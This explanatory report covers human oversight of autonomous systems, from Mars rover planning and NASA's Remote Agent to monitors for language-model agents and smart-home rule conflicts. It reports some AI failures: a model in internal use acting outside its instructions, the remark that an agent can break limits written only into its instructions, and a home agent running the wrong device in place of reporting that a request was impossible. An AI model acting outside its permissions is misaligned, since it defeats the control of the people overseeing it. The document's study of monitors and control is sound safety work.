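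The optional activities are better evidence of the benefit. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96 percent of them, which added about 7.7 percent to its other activities. The high completion rate mostly reflects forecasts on Earth that are still too cautious. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators mark activities as optional partly because the ground's power model then ignores them, and that many run even when the model would have predicted too little energy. The 7.7 percent is a better measure of extra work, although human planners might have fitted some of these activities into a master sequence. It also leaves out a benefit that Chien considers more valuable, which is that a rover that ends the day with more charge needs fewer sols for recharging and so finishes a series of observations sooner.

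Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a paper found a gain of more than 10 percent in the rover's science productivity. That figure depends on how productivity was defined and what was compared. Comparing the years before and after October 2023 would include the effects of different terrain and later driving software. Simulating the same days under both methods would avoid this, but the result would depend on assumptions about how people would have planned those days by hand.

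According to Chien, the mission has returned to the old method only for solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with communication. Waldram also mentions an update of the rover's software, and Hazelrig and colleagues add safe mode, a restricted state that follows a serious fault. So the team still uses the old method at times, but no anomaly has forced it to stop using the planner for normal planning. This is good evidence that the planner is workable but weaker evidence that it is safe, because the team could respond to a problem by narrowing a window or adding a rule instead of abandoning the planner.

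Waldram counted 25 incident reports connected with the new system by early 2025, about 15 percent of the mission's total since the changeover. Six concerned failed activities, and flaws in the heating data or its preparation caused more than half of these. Another problem arose because the planner saved so much energy. When the battery is almost full, rules that are sensible individually interact to waste energy. The planner keeps the computer awake to avoid overcharging the battery, which drains more charge than discarding the surplus would.

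All these figures except the reported 10 percent come from JPL staff who built, tested or introduced the planner. They know the system better than any outsider, but they also chose what to measure. An independent evaluation would need the original plans and the rover's records, including the activities the planner dropped.

### Giving up the exact schedule

The planner revises its schedule about 16 times per sol on average, and the number has ranged from 5 to 55 in flight. The timetable that people see before sending a plan is therefore only a forecast. Before the changeover, the developers told scientists that the planner would adjust only the times of their activities and that the scientists would still control the content. This was accurate for the first release. In the second, the planner can also change the order of activities and decide whether optional ones run.

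Nobody can check every way a sol could go. The totals for September 2025 average about 18 activities per sol. If each could end early, on time or late, there would be 3¹⁸ combinations, or about 387 million, before counting changes in temperature or charge.

The team originally planned to simulate many possible outcomes and prevent the bad ones. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, it now simulates the most likely case and deals with problems as they arise. The limits on the plan make this reasonable because they remove many possible differences between days. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and instruments on the same mast share its heating. The rover's fault protection also stays active if the forecast is wrong.

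However, the most likely case may not show unwelcome changes to the plan, which can happen when things finish early as well as late. For example, the more important of the two arm measurements might also need a camera that is busy until 10:15. The scheduler would then have to put that measurement at 11:00, leaving 10:00 for the other. If the camera became free before 10:00, the scheduler might move the important measurement to 10:00 and drop the other. A simulation that included only delays would miss this possibility.

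Ground software automatically looks for some fragile plans. If an activity needs heating and its start can move by less than 15 minutes, the software adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier. The helper wakes the rover and starts the heating early enough, but it uses some energy. Operators can also set a cutoff for an activity so that it can't run into the time a later one needs.

Reviewers should examine the edges of each window as well as the forecast. They can ask whether an activity would still be useful at its earliest and latest permitted times, if the order changed, or if the activity before it never ran. One activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, which happened to be a better time to see them. Nothing in the planner favored that hour, so within a wider window it could just as easily have picked a worse one.

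If people often object to what the planner did within its limits, the windows are too wide. Frequent dropped activities suggest that the windows are too narrow or the forecasts are poor. Operators who distrust the planner may keep tightening the windows until the plan is almost a master sequence again, which removes most of the benefit of letting the rover change it. After a surprise, engineers can rerun the scheduling code with the rover's actual starting conditions and follow each step of the decision.

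### Limits for language-model agents

The On Board Planner stays within its limits because they are set as times, amounts of charge or the status of an activity, all of which software can measure. Much of this design could also work for an agent built on a language model. But such an agent can break a limit that appears only in its instructions, just as it can depart from its own written plan. So a separate program that the agent can't change, like the filter in the STARS programme, has to check each action before it takes effect.

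For an agent that orders supplies for an office, the equivalents could be:

| On Board Planner | Ordering agent |
|---|---|
| Time windows | The program accepts orders only during office hours |
| Battery limits | It refuses any order that would take the month's total above £500 |
| Dependencies | It releases a payment only after the supplier confirms the stock |
| Limited calculation time | It stops the agent after 50 actions |
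| Return to the master sequence | Staff can switch back to ordering by hand |

The limit should apply to the total as well as to each action. If the program checked only that no order exceeded £100, the agent could place ten orders of £90 and spend £900. A cap of 50 actions guarantees that the agent stops, but it could leave an order half finished. The rover has cleanup commands for activities that it cuts short, and the agent needs something similar.

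The biggest difference is that the rover's planner arranges activities that people have already prepared, while a language model can compose new ones. A model allowed to order from three named suppliers has a clear limit, but one allowed to run any command on a computer could do far more than anyone could review. Some limits are also hard to measure. Software can enforce a budget, but it can't reliably enforce "buy nothing the finance team would object to", so a person has to approve the doubtful cases.

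The Perseverance team's approach to testing only partly carries over to language models. A language model may respond differently to the same request, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for the rover's scheduler. But the program that enforces the limits can be ordinary software, which engineers can test the way the Perseverance team tested its planner. Those tests remain valid when the office switches to a new language model, as long as the program and the actions it checks stay the same. Engineers also used outside checks for the drives that Claude planned, but they ran their simulation before sending the commands, so it couldn't enforce limits while the rover was driving.

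The phased release is the easiest part to copy. An office could first let the agent choose only when to place orders that people have already approved. Later it could let the agent combine those orders or change their sequence, and eventually add optional purchases within a small budget. Before each step, staff should check which orders the program refused and which permitted orders they would have stopped themselves.

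## Watching execution and stepping in

While a plan is running, the overseer compares what the machine does with the plan and steps in when a difference matters. Most differences are too minor to need intervention. Software such as the planner on Perseverance handles activities that finish early or late by itself, so people mainly need to hear about problems that it can't or shouldn't solve.

### Which departures matter

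The plan for the rover with the cold camera ends at minute 70, and the orbiter leaves at minute 90. If the rover starts warming the camera five minutes late, it can do everything five minutes later and still finish 15 minutes before the orbiter leaves, so an alarm about the delay would be unnecessary and would teach people to ignore alarms.

A weak heater is more serious. Suppose the camera has to warm by 40 degrees and should gain one degree a minute, but after 20 minutes it has gained only 12. At that rate, warming takes 67 minutes and the plan ends at minute 97. A monitor that only checks whether each step finishes on time will report nothing until minute 40. One that works out the effect on later steps can warn people at minute 20, while they still have time to consider sending a small preview instead.

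| What the monitor detects | Effect on the plan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warming starts 5 minutes late | 15 minutes of slack remain | Record it |
| The camera warms at 60 percent of the expected rate | The plan ends 7 minutes too late | Alert a person now |
| Charge after warming is 35 percent, not 55 | The plan would end at 10 percent, below the minimum | Hold the next step and alert a person |
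| No data arrive from the camera | Unknown | Mark the step as unknown and ask for data |
| The rover starts a drive that isn't in the plan | Nobody has assessed it | Stop the drive and alert a person |

Designers easily overlook missing data. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes ExecView, a display NASA used to follow a plan aboard a spacecraft. It coloured each activity as future, running, completed or overdue, and carried any change in timing forward to later activities. But ExecView couldn't handle lost data, so during the flight it showed some activities in the wrong state. A simpler display listed messages as they arrived and marked gaps in their numbering, so people could at least see that something was missing.

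### What a person can do

A person who decides to step in has several options, and each has its own risk:

| Intervention | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the rover before it takes the picture | The heater keeps using charge |
| Veto | Forbid the picture | Later steps may depend on it |
| Edit | Send a preview instead of the full picture | The new plan may contain new faults |
| Take over | Command the camera directly | The person and the software may send conflicting commands |
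| Fall back to a safe state | Switch off the instruments and wait for instructions | The rover loses the day's work |

Pausing a machine can be riskier than it looks. If keeping the camera warm takes as much power as warming it, an hour's pause uses 22.5 percent of the battery, and the rover would finish with 7.5 percent, below its minimum of 15 percent. Designers therefore need to specify what a paused machine keeps doing and how long it can wait before it should switch to a safe state.

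### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. Remote Agent combined a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program that worked out the state of the hardware from commands and sensor readings. People gave it goals, such as an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. It chose the turns, pictures and engine commands itself.

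The Remote Agent could command only the engine, the camera, the navigation and orientation systems, and some power switches. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable it. A separate program would then cut its connection to the rest of the spacecraft before shutting it down, so shutdown didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

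The team enforced another limit by misleading the agent with a simulated fault. About two months before the flight, the project decided to keep the camera on because switching it off might cause thermal problems. The developers had already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck on, so they kept this fault active throughout the run. The agent tried several times to switch the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on.

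The project also skipped a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence and went straight to a two-day run. An unrelated spacecraft fault and preparations for an asteroid encounter had left only one week for the experiment. Nayak and colleagues call the decision strong evidence that the project already trusted the agent, but lack of time explains it at least as well.

The run began on Monday, 17 May, and the developers soon grew worried because the planner was searching differently than it had in rehearsal. They later found that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground. Bernard and colleagues present the resulting plan as proof that the planner could cope with late changes. It could, but the team had also rehearsed a slightly different problem from the one the planner faced in flight, and learned this only because the planner behaved oddly.

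Around seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that the agent hadn't commanded the engine to stop. The agent was still running and sending data, but it had stopped carrying out the plan. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, explains that because the spacecraft was safe, the team avoided any action that might destroy evidence of the cause. A signal took more than 13.5 minutes to travel to the spacecraft and back. The team requested information by sending the agent individual commands, and ended the experiment late that afternoon. A back-up command, which the agent had issued when it started the engine, turned the engine off.

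The team could spend most of a day on diagnosis because the extra thrust didn't endanger the spacecraft. If it had, they would have needed to stop the engine first and might have lost useful evidence. It helps to settle that priority before a mission, because a team may disagree during a fault about whether to investigate or intervene.

### A bug that thousands of tests missed

Two parts of the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only if they ran in an unlucky order.

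*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997. A program checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, slept until a signal arrived. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the program missed the signal. The remedy is to prevent any interruption between these two steps.

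They found that earlier error with a model checker, which explores every order in which the parts of a simplified program can run. Simplifying the code took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. After the flight, they used a similar method to find the deadlock, without help from the people debugging the agent.

Ordinary testing had missed the deadlock. NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a developer as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. By the calculation used earlier for inserted faults, 3,000 independent successes would put the failure rate below about 0.1 percent, yet the deadlock occurred on the first day in space. The tests probably differed from the flight in some way that mattered, though the team may have been very unlucky. Havelund and colleagues say that nobody had anticipated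 the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

The developers wrote a fix overnight, but the project refused to send it because it hadn't had enough testing. Instead, the team ran a new six-hour experiment on Friday with the bug still in place and a procedure ready in case the problem recurred. It didn't, but a message about the engine never reached the agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and according to Bernard and colleagues, sending such readings at regular intervals would have avoided it.

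NASA reported that the two runs met all of the experiment's objectives. The objectives were to show that the agent could do certain things, such as replan after a failure, and a single success was enough for each. They didn't include measuring how reliably the agent would do these things over a long mission.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should use formal methods on the parts of such a system that many missions would share. They also recommended designing telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends home, early enough that developers can use it to find faults throughout development. Their most useful displays during the flight were those that presented data in the most obvious way.

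The deadlock also shows why a monitor has to look for missing events. The stalled agent was still sending data and reported no fault, so an alarm that depended on silence or an error message would not have gone off. The sign of trouble was that the engine kept running when it should have stopped. For Remote Agent, the ground team prepared a file of predicted events so the right specialists could be present. Software can use such a list to raise an alarm when an expected event doesn't happen.

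### Moving work from the ground to the crew

People on the ground oversaw Remote Agent. In its Autonomous Mission Operations demonstrations, NASA tested what happens when astronauts and their software take over work from flight controllers.

The first demonstration, as Frank describes it, used a mock deep-space habitat. Crews and controllers worked through routine activities, equipment failures and medical emergencies under three ranges of communication delay:

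| Simulated location | Delay |
|---|---|
| Near the Moon | 1.2 to 5 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroid | 50 seconds |
| Mars | 300 seconds |

The teams tried each combination of scenario and delay in two ways. One resembled current operations on the International Space Station. The other added planning and fault-management software, better displays, and rules for communicating despite the delay. Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both crews and controllers. The added support lowered workload for both groups and made coordination easier.

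Frank doesn't say by how much, and the improvements were introduced together, so the comparison can't show which helped. A planner may have mattered less than a sensible rule for sending messages. The delay for Mars was also short. If 300 seconds is the one-way figure, it is close to the shortest real delay and far below the longest.

A later trial aboard the Space Station lasted seven months. Astronauts managed a water-quality analyzer and a set of support laptops, work that ground teams normally did. For the analyzer, the software monitored 22 items of data, could detect 70 faults, and made plans of up to six activities under ten constraints. It also gave the crew diagrams and system descriptions that astronauts don't usually see.

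Crews used the software on 22 occasions, and the crews and software together had an 88 percent success rate in managing the analyzer. That rate can't refer to all 22 occasions, since 19 successes would be 86 percent and 20 would be 91. Frank's summary doesn't give the number of attempts or a comparable rate for ground controllers, so it shows that a crew can do this work but not whether it does so as well as ground controllers. It also doesn't separate the crew's mistakes from the software's, and a team would need that breakdown to decide what to change.

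Lower workload is good for a small crew, but it doesn't prove better oversight. People might feel less burdened because the software has organised the information well, or because they have stopped following what it does. Telling these apart requires measuring what people know about the system, as well as how hard they feel they are working.

### Why people who only watch take over badly

People who control a machine themselves keep track of its state because their next decision depends on it. Someone who only monitors the machine doesn't need to know its state until something goes wrong. By then, the software may have been compensating for a growing fault for some time, and the person has to work out what the software did, why that stopped working and what is still safe. Lack of practice makes this slower.

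Attention also fades over time. In Anthropic's test of command approvals, people blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, even though they had to answer every request. Someone who only watches a screen has less to keep them engaged, so their attention could plausibly decline as much or more, but the test didn't measure passive watching or taking over.

The Remote Agent team isn't a good guide to how well ordinary operators would monitor an agent, because its developers watched around the clock for only a few days and knew how the software worked internally. The spacecraft's operations team concentrated on key events and took breaks between them. This is a sensible way to limit fatigue if people know when the important events will happen, but it gives less protection against faults at other times.

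In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues propose a different arrangement for space crews, in which astronauts do other work while "on call" for the automation. Each astronaut has a software assistant that selects alerts based on their current role, location and preferences. When someone needs to take control, the assistant checks that they are authorized, prepares the automation for manual commands and prevents two people from sending conflicting ones. Another program monitors for human actions that could harm the life-support system.

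This design doesn't require people to watch continuously, which is realistic, but it makes them depend heavily on the alerts. Under the proposal, crews can define temporary alerts for unusual situations, but only once they know a situation is unusual. Schreckenghost and colleagues had not yet evaluated the architecture they describe, so their paper doesn't show whether people called in this way take over well.

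Another option is to have people control the machine regularly. This keeps their skills fresh and reminds them how the system behaves, but it takes back some of the time automation was meant to save. It also works only if the practice resembles the emergencies. An operator who steers a rover across flat ground every week may still not know what to do when its planner stops halfway through a drive.

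Whichever design a team chooses, an alert is more useful when it includes what has changed, what will follow and how long the person has to act. For example, "Camera warming at 60 percent of the expected rate; picture will miss the orbiter by 7 minutes; latest time to choose a preview is minute 75" gives the person details they would have to work out themselves if the alert were only "Camera fault."

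A team can use a simulator to test how well a person keeps track of an agent. The team runs a long, uneventful session, freezes the screens without warning, and asks the person monitoring the agent which step is running, what comes next and which limit is closest. It then introduces a fault and times how long the person takes to choose a safe response. Running the test after ten minutes of monitoring and again after two hours would show how much awareness people lose. The slower response time is the one to use when calculating whether a veto can arrive in time.

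### Blending human and automatic commands

Taking over doesn't have to mean that the software lets go. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, describe a mobile robot that adds a person's steering to its own:

*u* = *u*ᵣ + κ*u*ₕ

Here *u* is the robot's velocity, *u*ᵣ is the command from its navigation software, *u*ₕ is the person's command, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the person's command counts. It depends on the robot's distance *d* from the nearest forbidden region:

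κ = ρ(*d* − *d*ₛ) / [ρ(*d* − *d*ₛ) + ρ(ε + *d*ₛ − *d*)]

The function ρ(*s*) equals e^(−1/*s*) when *s* is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose the safety distance *d*ₛ and the width ε of a buffer around it. The person has full influence outside the buffer and none within the safety distance, with a smooth change in between.

Suppose both *d*ₛ and ε are one metre. The person steers towards a forbidden room at 0.6 metres per second, while the software steers directly away from it at 0.2:

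| Distance from the room | κ | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m or more | 1 | 0.40 m/s towards the room |
| 1.75 m | 0.94 | 0.36 m/s towards the room |
| 1.5 m | 0.50 | 0.10 m/s towards the room |
| 1.25 m | 0.06 | 0.16 m/s away from the room |
| 1 m or less | 0 | 0.20 m/s away from the room |

The robot stops about 1.4 metres from the room, where the two commands cancel out. Pushing harder would bring it closer, but never within one metre.

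At the boundary of a forbidden region, κ is zero, so only the software's command remains. If that command points directly away from the region, the robot can't enter. This proof of safety assumes that the command does point that way, that the robot moves exactly as commanded, and that the forbidden regions are correct. Besides dangerous places, the software also forbids any state from which the robot could no longer complete its mandatory task.

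In a simulated office, Guo and colleagues instructed a robot to make deliveries, never enter a certain room, and avoid a corridor if possible. The operator first drove it through the corridor. The software allowed this and inferred that the operator cared less about avoiding the corridor than about a short route. It reduced the weight on avoiding the corridor from 30 to 16.35 and revised the rest of the plan. When the operator later steered towards the forbidden room, κ approached zero and the robot continued with its plan.

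Learning from interventions saves people from repeating them, but one intervention is weak evidence of a lasting preference. The operator might have used the corridor only because somebody was waiting for an urgent delivery. The robot should therefore tell the person what it has inferred and let them reject it.

The rule also gives the person less control than it may seem to. It never reduces the software's command, so letting go of the joystick doesn't stop the robot. To hold the robot still, the person would have to cancel its movement exactly, which they couldn't do near a forbidden region, so the robot needs a separate stop button.

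### Whether a system that refuses is still overseen

The robot's refusal to enter the room can be a form of oversight, because people set that limit in advance. Their considered decision that the room is dangerous may deserve more weight than a hurried movement of a joystick. Without the limit, an operator who takes control to prevent an accident could cause it with one slip.

The case against refusal is that the limit may be wrong. Suppose a fire blocks the corridor and the only way out is through the forbidden room. An operator who can see the fire has information the software lacks, but their command has no effect, because the guarantee blocks every command that would break the limit, including correct ones. The same would happen if somebody had marked the wrong room on the map.

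A system that refuses some commands can still be under human oversight if the person can see the refusal and its reason, someone with authority can change the limit behind it quickly enough, and a stop command works regardless of that limit. Operators in the STARS programme, for example, could turn off its safety limits. Deep Space 1 had an off switch outside the agent's control. If an immediate stop would be dangerous, as it would be during a landing, the command should take the machine to the nearest safe state instead.

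A robot that decided for itself which orders to obey would not count as overseen, even if it usually chose well. People could predict what it would do and perhaps persuade it, but they couldn't rely on being able to change its behavior.

Making limits easy to change is also risky, because a confused operator will remove them if it takes only one click. It may be reasonable to require a second person's consent to remove a limit that protects people, provided the second person can answer before the danger becomes unavoidable.

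### When an agent leaves the approved plan

An agent can depart from an approved plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use acted outside its instructions. The company paused access to the model and restored limited access after adding safeguards, including a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user.

Remote Agent departed from its plan by failing to act, which a monitor can detect by checking a list of expected events. That list can miss extra actions, because an agent can complete every approved step on time and also do something nobody approved. To catch these, the monitor has to compare everything the agent does with what it has permission to do, using records from the tools and machines the agent operates rather than the agent's own account.

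A monitor can allow some actions that depart from the plan. Suppose people have approved a plan in which an office agent orders paper from one of three named suppliers. If the first has none, ordering the same paper from the second changes the plan but stays within the agent's permission, so the monitor can record the change without stopping the agent. If the agent tries to open an account with a fourth supplier, the monitor should block the action and refer it to a person, even if the paper is cheaper there.

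## Keeping residents in charge of a smart home

Residents overseeing a smart home have much the same tasks as a rover team, but they have no training and are usually busy with something else. They will notice that the bedroom is cold, but may not know which rule or request made it cold.

### How home systems decide what to do

Many home systems run on trigger-action rules. An example is "when the hall sensor detects motion, if it is dark, switch on the hall light". Motion is the trigger, darkness is a condition and switching on the light is the action. The software acts whenever the trigger and condition match, without checking what other rules are doing.

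A home planner starts from a goal, such as having the living room at 20°C by seven at the lowest cost, and schedules the heating to meet it. A language-model agent starts from ordinary speech, which can be vague. *Sasha* (2023) describes an early agent in which the model picks the relevant devices and writes a plan, which ordinary code then turns into device commands. The plan is a list of settings for an immediate request, or a new trigger-action rule for a lasting one. A resident who asks for a cosy living room might get dimmer lamps tonight or a rule that dims them every evening, so the system should show which of the two it has planned.

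| System | What the resident supplies | What the resident can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Triggers, conditions and actions | Each rule, but not easily how the rules interact |
| Planner | Goals and limits | The planned day, as far as the model is right |
| Language-model agent | A request in ordinary words | The commands, if the agent shows them before acting |

### A heater, a window and two sensible rules

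Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a home in which a heater warms a room until a motorised window opens, which cools the room and sets off the heater again. With invented numbers, the rules might be:

- **Heater:** switch on below 19°C and off at 23°C.
- **Window:** open above 22°C and close below 20°C.

Suppose it is winter. With the heater on, the room warms by 6 degrees an hour while the window is shut and cools by 12 degrees an hour while it is open.

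| Time | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 19°C | The heater comes on |
| 7:30 | 22°C | The window opens, with the heater still on |
| 7:40 | 20°C | The window closes |
| 8:00 | 22°C | The window opens again |

The room never reaches 23°C, so the heater runs all day. Both rules are doing exactly what their author asked for.

Software that only compares the wording of the rules will miss the conflict, because the rules command different devices. A checker also needs the facts that heaters raise the temperature and that open windows lower it in winter. Marghalani and colleagues store such facts as links in a graph of devices, rooms and rules. The conflict then appears as a loop, from the heater to the temperature to the window and back to the temperature.

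A planner can find the same conflict if someone adds the constraint "never heat with the window open". To reach 23°C, the room must first pass 22°C, at which point the window must open and the heating must stop. No plan satisfies both the two rules and the new constraint, so the planner can report the three as a nogood, a set of conflicting constraints like those MAPGEN produced for the Mars rovers.

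Neither program can tell which rule to change, because that depends on what the window is for. The software should ask the resident, describing the problem in terms of something they could see: "On cold days the window opens while the heater is running. Is it meant to cool the room in summer, or to let in fresh air?" If the window is for cooling, its threshold can be raised to 25°C, above the point where the heater stops. If it is for fresh air, it can open for ten minutes at a set time with the heater off. Before the resident agrees to a change, the software should show the result. With the higher threshold, the heater runs from 7:00 to 7:40 and the window stays shut.

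Showing the result matters because an obvious repair can fail. Suppose the resident adds "only if the heater is off" to the window rule. If the software treats "above 22°C" as an event, it checks the heater once, as the room passes 22°C. The heater is still on, so the window stays shut. If the software treats "above 22°C" as a state, it keeps checking and opens the window when the heater switches off at 23°C, letting out the heat the resident has just paid for.

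Other conflicts depend on where things are in the home. In another example from Marghalani and colleagues, a robot vacuum on a cleaning schedule passes the motion sensor in the entrance hall while everyone is out. One rule marks the home as occupied when the sensor detects motion, and another unlocks the front door during the day if the home is occupied. As a result, the door unlocks while the flat is empty.

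Their system, SHACR, looks for such conflicts, explains them and proposes repairs, but a person has to approve a repair before it changes the graph. They tested it on 203 rules from 70 apartments in a controlled testbed. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed conflicts or false alarms and falls as either increases. A language model scored 0.59 without the graph, 0.79 with it, and 0.95 with the graph and some worked examples. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.95 would mean missing one conflict in 20. The score doesn't measure whether residents approve the right repair. Somebody also has to keep the graph accurate, since a vacuum may take a new route after the sofa is moved.

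### How people write and debug household rules

Many people who write rules for smart homes confuse events with states. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, argued that earlier extensions of rule-writing tools had neglected the distinction. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, still described the confusion as frequent among non-programmers, and investigated which wording helps. It is one of several sources of error. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug, involving control flow, timing and mistaken expectations of what the system will do.

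People also think in terms that sensors don't measure directly. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), 40 participants wrote household reminders in everyday language. They tied 47 reminders to an activity, such as leaving the house, and only eight to a sensor reading. Software has to infer from sensor readings that someone is leaving, and a resident who sees only the finished reminder can't tell how well it does that.

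Sharing a home makes unplanned interactions between rules more likely. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) includes a survey about rules that can trigger each other, with 79 valid responses. Individuals found these rules less appealing than a comparison set from a popular rule-sharing website, but the researchers concluded that groups of three or more people were quite likely to adopt all the rules between them. The survey measured what people would be willing to use, so it doesn't show how often such chains occur in real homes.

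Software can find loops and contradictions in rules by logic, but it can't find a condition that somebody forgot. "Send me a message when the hall light comes on" is a valid rule even if the resident meant it only for holidays. Tools that show what a rule will do, or has done, give people a chance to notice the missing condition. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes EUDebug, a tool that flags possible problems and simulates the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped them identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. *My IoT Puzzle* reports that feedback and explanations helped people correct the conflicts they encountered.

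Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* as the first empirical study of the whole debugging process, including how well people ultimately fix incorrect automations. The success of the fix is what matters for oversight, because a resident can understand an explanation and still choose the wrong repair, such as "only if the heater is off".

*Learning about End-User Development for Smart Homes* (2015) reports on a longer trial in real homes, in which a system called SPOK ran for four months in five homes. SPOK offered timelines of past events, a graph of which parts depended on which, and marks beside each rule showing how often it had fired and what it was waiting for. A similar counter would let a resident spot the loop between the heater and the window without any knowledge of logic, because it would show that the window had opened 16 times by three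 in the afternoon. But the five homes belonged to members of the project, who refined the system every week, so the trial is weak evidence of how well SPOK would work for a resident who can't ask the developers what went wrong.

### Planners in lived-in spaces

Amedeo Cesta and Gabriella Cortellessa, who worked on the Mars Express planning tools, also helped bring scheduling software into the home. *Monitoring Older People with the RoboCare Domestic Environment* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that combined sensors, a domestic robot and a scheduler to support older people living independently. The team developed it in a recreated three-room flat.

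The scheduler kept track of a pattern of daily activities and the time limits between them. Suppose a resident should take a tablet within an hour after lunch, or

0 ≤ *t*(tablet) − *t*(lunch) ≤ 60 minutes

If lunch ends at 12:30 and the sensors have not detected the resident taking a tablet by 13:30, the plan's time limit has been broken. A rover's planner would move or drop the activity, but a home planner can't because the resident controls it, so RoboCare responded to broken limits by starting a conversation with the resident. The resident may have forgotten the tablet, decided against it, or taken it where no sensor could see. Asking "Have you had your tablet?" suits all of these cases, whereas saying "Take your tablet now" could lead to a double dose.

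The evaluation measured how acceptable and useful older people found the system, how they wanted to interact with it, and how they responded emotionally. *Proactive Assistive Technology*, by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, likewise examined older people's perceptions of assistive robots and automated homes. Attitudes matter because people will switch off a system they dislike, but measuring them doesn't show how many missed activities the system caught or how often it interrupted someone who had done nothing wrong.

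A stay in a test home comes closer to daily life. *Realization and User Evaluation of a Companion Robot* (Schroeter, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) describes such stays, for which the European project CompanionAble invited people with mild cognitive impairment to live with a mobile robot. But researchers chose and set up the house, so these stays can't show whether residents keep control of a system that has to fit around their own furniture, habits and relatives.

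*Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (2017) describes Mr.Jones, a planning agent that ran a smart room in an IBM laboratory and helped with meetings. Its Engage component monitored the room and used plan recognition to infer the group's task. Its Orchestrate component generated plans, displayed them and tracked their progress. Inferring the task before planning also suits a home, since residents rarely state their goals to the system. But a meeting usually has one purpose, while people in a family kitchen may be cooking, doing homework and looking for keys at the same time. If the software infers the wrong task, its plan will serve the wrong person, so it should show residents the inferred task before acting on it.

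### Tests of language-model home agents

Most of the recent test results come from simulations. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, tested 18 models in a simulated home on 600 requests. Half of the requests were impossible, for example because the device didn't exist, and the agent had to recognise this and explain it. These are the success rates of two of the stronger models:

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
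|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Respond to a vague complaint | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Act at a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| Make two devices finish in step | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 scored only 44 percent on vague complaints, partly because it faded the lights over two or three seconds and the simulator checked them immediately. Waiting three more seconds before checking raised the score to 62 percent. Its mistakes with impossible requests are more worrying. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that wasn't there, it ran the one in the living room instead of telling the user that the kitchen didn't have one.

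Scheduled commands are hard partly because they fail silently. The simulator confirms that it has stored a command but, like real platforms, doesn't check whether the command will work at the scheduled time. Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own schedule helped little. It recovered from at most 18.5 percent of failures when one device had to wait for another, and from none when two devices had to finish together. When it received immediate notice of a failure, it recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases. Seo and colleagues consider such immediate detection impractical in a changing home. They are probably too pessimistic about simple commands, because software can check a lamp a minute after the scheduled time and alert the resident if its state doesn't match the request.

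*SMH-Bench* (2026), from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, also used a simulation, testing 13 models on 1,100 tasks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 85.2 percent of tasks when it could inspect the home step by step, but in only 64 percent of tasks that involved setting up an automation. A mistake in an automation can do more harm than a single wrong command, because the automation keeps running. Newer models have come out since both tests and would probably score higher.

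Detecting problems that nobody has mentioned is a separate skill. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 records of device states and events, built from real and synthetic data with simulated faults. The faults included an air conditioner cooling a room while the heater was on, and a door left unlocked while the resident was away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged 66.1 percent of the single snapshots and 57.8 percent of the sequences that required following events over time. Residents shouldn't rely on such a model as their only alarm, especially since simple rules can catch both of these faults.

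Evidence from real homes is less systematic. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put smart speakers in the homes of 15 people aged 66 to 94 for four weeks to study errors and how people recovered from them. They recorded 2,552 interactions, or about six per person per day. The setting is right, but talking to a smart speaker is simpler than supervising an agent that plans.

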